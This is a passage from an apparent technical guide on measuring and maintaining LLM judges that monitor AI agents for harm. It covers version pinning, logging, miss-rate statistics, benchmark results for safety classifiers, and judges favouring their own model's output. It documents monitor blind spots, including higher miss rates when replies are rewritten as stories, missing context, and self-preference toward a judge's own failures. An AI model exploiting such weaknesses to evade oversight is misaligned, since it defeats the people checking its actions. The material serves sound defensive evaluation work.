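An operator who self-hosts the judge can confirm that it is running the weights they tested by recording the file's hash and checking it each time the judge starts. No provider can retire that copy, reroute its requests or put a filter in front of it. The operator should also hash the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, and the prompt template, because a change to either can alter the scores.

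A matching hash doesn't guarantee the same scores. The operator still has to choose a numerical precision and keep the serving software fixed, because a new software version can change the results, as can a new chip. A self-hosting operator could run into a compiler bug like Anthropic's and would have fewer engineers to find it. Security patches will also eventually force software upgrades. With self-hosting, though, the operator knows when each upgrade happens, can test the judge before and after, and can go back to the old version if the scores change.

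Self-hosting also costs money when the judge is idle, because the operator needs enough hardware for the busiest hour. And a model that is cheap to run may be a worse judge. On the set of 419 examples that Yang and colleagues used, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 67.8% of the time, while the best judge, GLM-5.1, was right 90.0%. On another set, the gap between Qwen3 and the best judge was only about nine points. Newer open models may do better, and neither result is about harm. For a narrow task, a small model may be the better choice. The tiny detector outperformed prompted judges at finding agents' false successes, and it doesn't need a rented model.

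Replicate's content-hashed versions fall between renting and self-hosting. The operator records the hash of the version it tested and keeps calling that version, while Replicate runs the machines. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other fifteen companies they examined. But Replicate, like most hosts, doesn't disclose the precision it uses. Renting an open model from another host doesn't guarantee a fixed judge either. Groq, for example, automatically redirects requests for older versions of Llama, Meta's open model, to newer ones.

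For an operator with labelled examples and time to test, a pinned snapshot is probably the best default, because it gives access to the strongest models and lets the operator decide when most changes happen. The operator can also get some of the benefit of updates by sending a small share of items to the provider's newest model and comparing the verdicts. Doing this for 5% of items adds about 5% to the bill if the prices are similar. Self-hosting makes more sense when the operator needs to reproduce verdicts years later or can't send the data to another company.

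### What to log with every verdict

Under any of these arrangements, an operator who wants to explain an odd verdict later needs a record of how the monitor produced it.

| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Model identifier requested and identifier returned | A redirected name |
| Host and endpoint | Differences between services that offer the same model |
| Date and time | A match with an announcement or an outage |
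| Hash of the prompt | An edited rubric |
| Settings, including reasoning level and API version | A changed default or a withdrawn option |
| Raw output | Refusals, new formatting or a different style of reasoning |
| Parse status | Verdicts the program couldn't read |
| Threshold | A changed rule applied to an unchanged score |

The prompt hash should cover the rubric without the item under review, or every verdict will have a different hash. The operator also needs to keep the text of the rubric, because it can't be recovered from the hash, and the items, so that they can be scored again. Those items may be private or dangerous, so the log needs access controls and a deletion date. The safest place for all this is the operator's own systems. OpenAI scheduled its stored-prompt feature and its evaluation platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, so customers who had kept rubrics or tests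 there had to move them.

Operators can also use logged settings to explain sudden failures. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated October 21, 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error. An operator who had set the temperature to zero for every verdict would have to drop the setting when moving to that version. A log that includes the API version would show when the operator moved.

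The raw output and parse status are easy to leave out, as Yang and colleagues did when they had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, again as a test of quality scoring. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated GLM-5.1, the final verdict was 31.7 percentage points more accurate than the first-round verdict. But if the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A and saved neither the raw text nor a note that parsing had failed. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from unreadable first answers. A safety monitor that records unreadable verdicts as "safe" would have the same problem.

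### What to ask of a provider

An operator with some bargaining power can ask for a contract that requires advance notice of changes to filters, routing and numerical precision, as well as of retirements. It can also ask that requests to a retired judge fail with an error instead of going to another model. OpenAI already includes a shutdown date in its machine-readable list of models, so a program can check for it every day. In some cases, OpenAI also sells dedicated capacity that keeps a model available after its shutdown date.

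The old and new judges should be available together for long enough to score the same items. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon five weeks before the date it will reroute Argon's requests, but announced that date only two weeks ahead. An operator who waited for the announcement would have two weeks to collect and label examples and choose a new threshold.

The contract should also explicitly permit testing the judge. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or may discourage it. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns.

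The broader clauses probably pose little risk to an operator who privately tests its own judge, since OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to test replacement models before moving to them. The risk seems greater for an auditor who publishes comparisons or a company that sells its own monitor. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in governance, auditing and academic research. But they suggest it could require non-commercial intent, which might exclude paid auditors and most operators, so written permission would still be useful.

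### Disclosure triggers and EU law

Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a provider must disclose a change.

- **Capability trigger:** A full re-evaluation would follow if a change moved benchmark results past a set threshold, significantly altered what the model refuses in a fixed set of safety tests, or introduced a new dangerous capability.
- **Drift trigger:** The provider would have to update its documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shifted past a threshold. One example is a change in how often it follows a required output format.
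- **Component trigger:** The provider would have to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, reasoning budgets or tokenizers.

The component trigger would probably help the operator of a judge most, because it applies even when the provider sees no change in behaviour. But its list omits numerical precision, so a provider that moved a judge from 16 bits to 4 might have to disclose this only if the drift tests detected it. Those tests could easily miss a shift in the few borderline cases that matter to a particular monitor. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers could tune their models to the reference tests while behaviour changes elsewhere, and suggest rotating the tests or keeping some private. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

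Existing EU law is less specific. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to update their technical documentation and the information they give to companies that build on the models. Providers must also evaluate models with systemic risk. The voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice adds detail on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. In a 2026 review, Abraham and Bucknall find that these frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a provider must disclose a change or repeat an evaluation. An operator therefore can't count on the law for a warning before a hosted judge changes.

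The European Commission's guidelines include a rough threshold for a substantial modification, but the threshold is based on computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. A provider can add a content filter or reroute a judge's requests without training the model, so neither change would come near the threshold.

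## Measuring what the judge misses

To find out how much harm a judge misses, an operator has to test it on items that people have already labelled. Checking the alarm queue isn't enough, because it doesn't contain the harmful items that the judge passed.

### Why overall agreement hides misses

Developers often describe a judge by its rate of agreement with human reviewers, but this rate is close to useless when harm is rare. In the earlier example, 50 of an operator's 100,000 daily actions are harmful, so a judge that approved every action would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.95% of the time.

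Agreement can mislead even when harm is fairly common. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety classifiers on about 35,000 replies to Chinese prompts. They had disguised the prompts to get past a model's safeguards, and about 20% of the replies were unsafe. The table compares four classifiers with a hypothetical judge that marks every reply safe.

| Judge | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
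|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 79.9% | 100% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 82.1% | 76.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 82.1% | 56.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 83.6% | 54.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe | 80.1% | 39.8% | 14.9% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 82.7% | 36.5% | 12.4% |

WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard have almost the same accuracy, but WildGuard misses twice as many unsafe replies. The most accurate setting in the table misses more than half. These miss rates are approximate, because other AI models supplied most of the reference labels and human experts checked only samples. If the labelling models made the same mistake as a classifier, that mistake counted as a correct answer.

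An operator should report the miss rate and false-alarm rate for each category of harm, along with the number of items used to calculate each rate.

### Building the test set

A judge's published error rates may not hold for an operator's own traffic. WildGuard missed 77% of the unsafe replies in the Chinese test, but only 2% in an English test in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025). Neither figure would help much in estimating what WildGuard would miss when monitoring an agent that runs database commands.

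The operator should first write down what counts as harmful in each category, with borderline examples, and then collect items from its own logs. Random sampling alone won't find enough harm. At a base rate of 0.05%, reviewers would have to label about 400,000 actions to find 200 harmful ones. The operator needs to look in places where harm is more likely:

- **Incidents and complaints.** These include real misses, but only those that somebody noticed.
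- **Passed items that look suspicious.** They may have scored just below the threshold, or a second detector may have flagged them.
- **Staged attempts.** Staff can try to make the agent cause harm in a test environment. This is the easiest way to fill a rare category, though staged items may not look much like real ones.
- **Confirmed alarms.** The current judge caught all of these, so they can't show what it misses. They are still useful for testing its successor.

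Each item should include a note of its source, because the judge may miss staged attempts at a very different rate from real incidents.

Reviewers can find a judge's misses much faster by checking items that the judge passed but a second detector flagged. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm and no text. They had two people label 200 replies from a model in safety training. The final human label was "harmful" for 13.3% of the replies that Jev confidently passed and the classifier Qwen3Guard flagged, compared with about 0.1% of those that both passed. Reviewers still have to sample the items that both passed, because that group is usually far larger and even 0.1% of it can add up to many misses.

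If reviewers sample some groups more heavily than others, they need to weight the results. Suppose they label 200 of 2,000 items in one group and 200 of 90,000 in another. Each harmful item they find stands for 10 in the first group and 450 in the second.

The test set also needs two kinds of harmless items. A large random sample of ordinary traffic gives the false-alarm rate that determines the reviewers' workload. A smaller collection of difficult cases, such as refusals that mention weapons, shows what kinds of harmless text the judge wrongly flags. The operator should keep the two sets separate, or the difficult cases will inflate the false-alarm rate.

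At least two people should label each item without seeing the judge's verdict. They should see the full record of what happened, including anything in it that the monitor doesn't show the judge. Sometimes they will disagree, even with shared guidelines. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Lee, Moon and colleagues' annotators scored only 0.21, while those in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), who labelled 2,869 replies, reached 0.75. One option is to keep a "disputed" label, as *Who Judges the Judges?* did, and calculate the miss rate with and without those items.

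The operator should choose the rubric and threshold using one part of the set and measure error rates on another, since a judge will usually look better on the items used to tune it. The set also needs new items as the agent and its users change. A fixed set can also make a judge look more accurate than it is when it reviews its own model's work.

Labelling is expensive, but rescoring the labelled items costs very little. Lee, Moon and colleagues paid $0.14 to run 4,324 items through a new version of Jev. The operator can use the same items to test later versions, and can score a fixed group of them repeatedly to look for judge drift.

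### Testing the whole monitor

The test items should go through the whole monitor, because a judge can detect a problem without the monitor raising an alarm. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined this in an agent that took orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The problems mostly concerned quality, such as wrong items in the cart, though a few involved allergies.

Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 test conversations, and the automated check flagged none. The judge had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But its rubric had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". None of the notes could have raised an alarm, because the check that blocked releases did not use the judge's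 scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule.

An operator who tested that judge by reading its notes would have thought it fairly observant. But the monitor caught nothing, and using a better model in it would not have changed that.

### How many harmful items are enough

Suppose the judge catches every harmful item in the test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent harmful items is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

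*m* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If the judge misses none of 30 harmful items, the operator can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 10%. Lowering that bound to 3% takes 100 items with no misses, and lowering it to 1% takes 300. The same calculation gives an upper bound on the catch rate when a check catches nothing. Zhang and colleagues used it to conclude that a check that caught none of 23 defects probably catches fewer than 13% of such defects.

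The *n* in this formula counts only harmful items, but it is easy to mistakenly use the number of passed actions reviewed. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 passed actions and find none harmful. This shows with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of passed actions are harmful. The judge passes almost 99,000 actions a day, so as many as 99 harmful ones could still get through daily. If the judge catches 45 a day, its miss rate could be as high as 69%.

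Even when the test finds misses, the miss rate can be very uncertain. Auto mode's miss rate was 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

Comparing two versions takes more items. For catch rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, the operator needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 harmful items per version. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 per version. These figures assume a separate sample for each version. Scoring the same items with both versions usually reduces the number needed.

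The operator needs 200 items for each category it wants to check, or 2,600 for all 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation service. Few small operators will manage that. They could collect 200 items for the one or two most dangerous categories and accept rough figures for the rest. If the judge misses none of the 20 items in a category, its true miss rate could still be about 15%.

Near-duplicate test items add little information. If staff reword ten incidents twenty times each, they have 200 items, but a judge that misses one version of an incident will probably miss the others, so the effective sample size is closer to ten.

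### Correcting the alarm count

With measured error rates, an operator can estimate how much harm there is in the traffic as a whole. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items the judge catches, or 1 minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of harmless items it passes, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The flag rate is the share of all items it flags. Rearranging the earlier formula for the number of alarms to find the base rate, here called the true rate, gives

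true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

In the running example, the judge starts with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and flags 1.0445% of actions. The correction gives (0.010445 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.0005, the true base rate of 0.05%. After the update, the flag rate falls to 0.53475%. If the operator still uses the old error rates, the correction gives (0.0053475 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or about −0.52%. Using the new sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 99.5% gives 0.05% again.

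If the estimated rate of harm is negative, the operator knows that something is wrong, because a true rate can't be below zero. But software may hide this if it uses the confidence interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend, which replaces negative values with zero. On a dashboard, that would look like a day without harm, so the operator should keep the raw value as well.

A smaller change in the judge could produce a wrong but believable answer. If the miss rate rose to 30% but the false-alarm rate fell only from 1% to 0.98%, the formula with the old rates would give about 0.016%. The operator would think harm had fallen by two-thirds, when the judge was actually missing three times as much of it.

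The correction is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when harm is rare. Suppose the operator measures that rate on 2,000 harmless items and the judge flags 20. The estimate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.65% to 1.54%. Putting the ends of that interval into the formula gives base rates from below zero to 0.44%, which is almost nine times the true figure. The variance formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues' paper implies that the best test set for a given labelling budget here would have about 660 harmless items for every harmful one. But the operator needs harmful items to measure the miss rate, so a test set that is good for estimating the base rate can be poor for measuring the miss rate, and vice versa.

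Most operators with rare harm can use a simpler method. If reviewers check every alarm, the operator can divide the number of real alarms by the catch rate to estimate the number of harmful actions. In the example, this gives 45 / 0.9 = 50 harmful actions a day, without needing the false-alarm rate. This method also fails if the catch rate is out of date. After the update, the operator would calculate 35 / 0.9, or about 39, and again conclude that harm had fallen.

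The judge's error rates can also go out of date when the monitored model changes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of harmful items changes, as long as the judge's error rates on harmful and on harmless items stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. Fiedler had Mistral Large mark answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which the correction divides by, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. A value near zero means that the judge hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and dividing by it magnifies any error. In one comparison, reusing a single set of error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Fiedler tested judgments of correctness, not harm,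 but an operator who replaces the monitored agent should still expect to need new labels, even if the judge stays the same.

### How reliable safety judges have been

In the English test mentioned earlier, Eiras and colleagues checked whether four open classifiers, acting as judges, would change their verdicts if a reply had the same content in a different style. They had a model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator almost always gave the rewritten reply the same label as the original.

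| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose the most, by 0.24, which means it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful replies. WildGuard missed five more, which could partly be chance. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more stories, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made little difference. If an operator's agent writes in an unusual style, or starts to after an update, the test set should include examples of that style. Text written deliberately to fool a judge can raise a judge's miss rate much more than a change of style can.

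*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier) on replies from four open models under attack. People labelled 6,642 replies, rating 1,437 harmful, and the study compared the judges' verdicts with those labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply. For plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem.

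An ordinary monitor would probably do better than this result suggests. To save labelling time, the researchers only labelled replies that another classifier had already flagged. The harmless replies in the sample were therefore ones that tend to fool a classifier, and the sample left out any harmful replies that the first classifier missed. The study is strong evidence that judges raise false alarms on attacked models, but it can't measure their miss rate on all traffic. An operator who builds a test set from the alarm queue would also leave out the harmful replies that the monitor missed.

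General models have this problem too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Command A, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Each judged 300 English replies about topics such as credit, visas and hiring, and 56 about violence, crime and similar harms. The researchers also translated the replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

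The judges agreed reasonably well on whether the English replies about violence were safe, with a chance-corrected score of 0.60, but the score fell to 0.42 in Telugu. Their ratings of the financial advice in English matched 74% of the time, but the chance-corrected score was −0.04, so they agreed no more than chance would predict. Haiku rated most of the advice unsafe and the others didn't. In one case, Gemini called a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which lacked them too. Nobody labelled these replies by hand, so the study can't show which judge was right, but it does show that the choice of judge could decide whether a monitor for financial advice raises many alarms or almost none.

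Some judges make the opposite error and flag too much. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged replies from agents with long-term memory. It missed only 2 of 177 harmful replies but flagged 112 of 678 harmless ones. The judges in *Structured Visual Narratives* made both errors on replies to harmless prompts, flagging 23% of the harmless replies and missing 42% of the harmful ones, although the second figure is based on only about 45 replies.

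### Whether newer judges do better

The four classifiers in *Know Thy Judge* and the four in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are all old by late 2026. Newer classifiers did better than WildGuard on the disguised Chinese prompts, but the best of the seven still missed more than a third of the unsafe replies.

In a study by Lee, Moon and colleagues, Jev confidently passed ten replies that the annotators' final labels marked as harmful. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of the ten. These replies had already got past one judge, so the result doesn't mean that the stronger models miss 90% of all harmful replies. Also, none of the ten was called harmful by both annotators, so some may not have been misses. Where Jev was unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless replies, while the older GPT-4o mini flagged 58%.

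Jev itself improved very little between versions. On a separate set of 267 harmful replies, the old version confidently missed 30 and the new one missed 29. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three frontier models as judges of mental-health conversations and found none reliable for grading safety. Newer judges may well make fewer mistakes overall, but these studies give operators little reason to assume that the next judge will miss less of the harm that matters in their own traffic.

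### What the judge can see

Even a capable judge can miss violations when it sees too little context. For example, if a customer-service agent refunds $400, a judge that sees only the refund command can't tell whether the refund follows company policy.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much this matters for factual errors, but did not test harm detection. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that its sources didn't provide the answer. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the researchers also showed the judge the sources, it pointed to a passage that gave a price range.

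They then gave three judges 1,100 claims, with and without the source documents. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims it flagged and the share of sound claims it passed. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but without the sources it scored lower than Gemini did with them.

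Giving the judge more material doesn't always help. In another of their tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it found with the full source. Adding an unrelated document raised its false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. Extra material also made auto mode's judge worse. An operator should test each addition on labelled items and check both error rates.

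A short explanation can help when the judge doesn't know a term. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Alloula, Licini and colleagues tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 194 prompts containing recent slang or events. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations didn't consistently help on a multilingual set with regional terms, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms.

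The judges adapted much less to a new definition of harm. When the researchers changed the safety policy in the prompt, the judges mostly kept applying the safety standards they had learned in training. An operator whose rubric forbids something usually acceptable, or allows something usually forbidden, needs test items for those rules.

When the judge misses something, reviewers can look at just the material the judge saw and ask whether they would have caught it. If they wouldn't have, the operator should change what the monitor shows the judge before paying for a stronger model. If the evidence was there, the problem is more likely to be the rubric, the threshold or the model.

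## Checking whether the judge favours the monitored model

A judge with a low overall miss rate can still be too lenient with a particular agent. Operators have reason to check for this, because the judge and the agent often come from the same company, as they do in auto mode and Auto-review.

Three effects could make a judge lenient. Self-preference, in the strict sense, is a judge's favouritism towards text from its own model. Family preference is the same favouritism towards text from related models, such as a smaller model from the same company. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer when the conversation shows it as the model's own earlier step than when a user submits the same action for review. An operator can avoid self-attribution bias by changing the layout of the judge's prompt, but may have to change judges to avoid the other two.

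A provider can cause a model to judge itself without the operator noticing. In October 2026, Google rerouted the name Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash in the Gemini API. If an operator had been using Gemini 3.5 Flash through that API to judge an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, the same model would then have been both judge and agent.

Nearly all the evidence on self-preference and family preference comes from quality scoring. Some of the evidence on self-attribution bias concerns insecure code and leaked documents, which is closer to a safety monitor's work.

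### Early studies of recognition, familiarity and family

The early studies used models that are now obsolete, but researchers still debate the explanations they introduced. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare unlabelled summaries of news articles. The models tended to choose their own. For every pair of models, the rates at which each chose its own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%, so better writing couldn't explain both preferences. Without human ratings, the researchers couldn't tell which judge was biased.

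GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained to recognise their own summaries, the models that got better at it also preferred those summaries more strongly. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but a correlation can't prove it.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

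Wataoka and colleagues thought the cause might be familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. If a model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*].

A model's own text usually has low perplexity, which means the model can easily predict it. Most of the open models in the study favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the answers were their own. The researchers couldn't get perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, so they couldn't test whether low perplexity explained that bias.

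Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated self-preference from family preference. They collected human scores for 5,364 answers from nine models and fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = judge's usual level + slope × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus.

The first two terms allow for a judge that is stricter than people or uses a narrower range of scores. After that adjustment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

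### Tests on newer models

Newer models still show self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

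This method compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, so it doesn't mistake a model's good answers for bias. Counting how often a judge picks itself would give a very different result. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Its bias was 0.97 places, much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not that the other judges were right.

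Most monitors compare a score with a threshold rather than rank answers, and the scores in this study gave less clear evidence of favouritism than the rankings did. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did. It may be strict with all answers, so an operator checking whether a judge is lenient with its own model also has to measure how strict it is with other models.

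Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* that a simple comparison can be badly misleading. They tested whether judges favour their own model family, using four older open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge scored its own text. In head-to-head comparisons, the Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available votes and the other families' answers about 46%, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7%, slightly less than it gave the others. These figures make the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair.

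But Qwen's answers were better. The other three judges gave them 54.4% of the votes, and gave Yi's answers only 42.1%. When each judge is compared with the other judges on the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges both favour their own family's answers by 7.6 points. The weakness of Yi's answers had hidden the Yi judge's bias. Across the four families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

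### Whether the favoured answers are simply better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, in which case its preference is good judgement. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where a program can check the answers. They looked at pairs of one right and one wrong answer. On the mathematics problems, when the largest Qwen 2.5 model preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time.

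So the objection is largely correct, but it offers little reassurance to someone running a monitor. When the same model's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right, the model still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. A safety judge is there to catch the agent's failures, so it is of little use if it is reliable only when the agent has done well.

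Another explanation for those figures is that a model that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognise anyone's wrong answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge just can't recognise wrong answers, it should choose the substitute as often as its own.

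Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On the summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries, although GPT-5 rather than a person decided which were inferior.

The remaining 10.4% was unevenly spread. On factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and for Qwen 2.5 72B the gap was 19 points. These gaps are large enough to worry about, though they rest on only 58 and 50 questions respectively. The control also affects what an operator should do. If the judge errs because the items are hard, an unrelated judge of the same ability may miss them too, so the operator needs a more capable judge or better evidence in the prompt.

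In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then judge one another's choices. The ingredients had fixed wording, so a judge couldn't favour its own writing style. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

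That result suggests that much of the bias comes from how text is written. Similarly, when Awuni and colleagues added a measure of how predictable each answer was to the judge, the family effect in their regression fell by 61%, though they warn that this doesn't prove predictability caused the effect. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that the bias was more closely linked to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity. An operator can measure the bias even though its cause is still unsettled.

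### The closest evidence on miss rates

Pombal and colleagues also came closest to measuring what an operator needs. Their judges looked at one output at a time and decided whether it met a specific requirement, much as a safety judge does. A program had already established the truth, for example by running the tests for a piece of code. The researchers then calculated

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

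A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. If "failure" meant a harmful action, the ratio would compare two miss rates.

| Judge | Ratio on code tests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 16.6 to 24.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.0 | 4.9 to 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.1 |

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in the study, with 97% of its verdicts on the code tests correct. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the judge that was most lenient with its own output. A ratio of 20 doesn't give the miss rates, because a judge could reach it by passing 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models', or 2% and 0.1%.

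GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its failures may be unusually hard to spot. To control for this, the researchers grouped the outputs by how often the study's twelve judges had misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that contained any of its failures. The control made more difference for gpt-oss-120b, whose ratio fell to 1.1 among the hardest outputs.

The bias was much weaker when the task was to follow simple instructions such as "no commas". Most ratios on that task were close to 1, and GPT-5's was 1.5 with an interval of 0.5 to 2.5. An operator therefore can't apply a ratio measured on one task to another.

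On medical conversations, self-preference was worse for requirements that described something the answer should not do. Most safety rubrics consist of such requirements, so they may be more prone to this bias than the average quality rubric. The medical result is weaker evidence, because a majority vote of five models served as the ground truth. On the instruction-following task, a panel of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

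### When the action appears as the judge's own

Some agents check their own work. For example, a coding agent writes a patch, and the developer then asks it in the same conversation whether the patch is safe to merge. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models are worse at monitoring work in this arrangement than when they judge the same work outside it.

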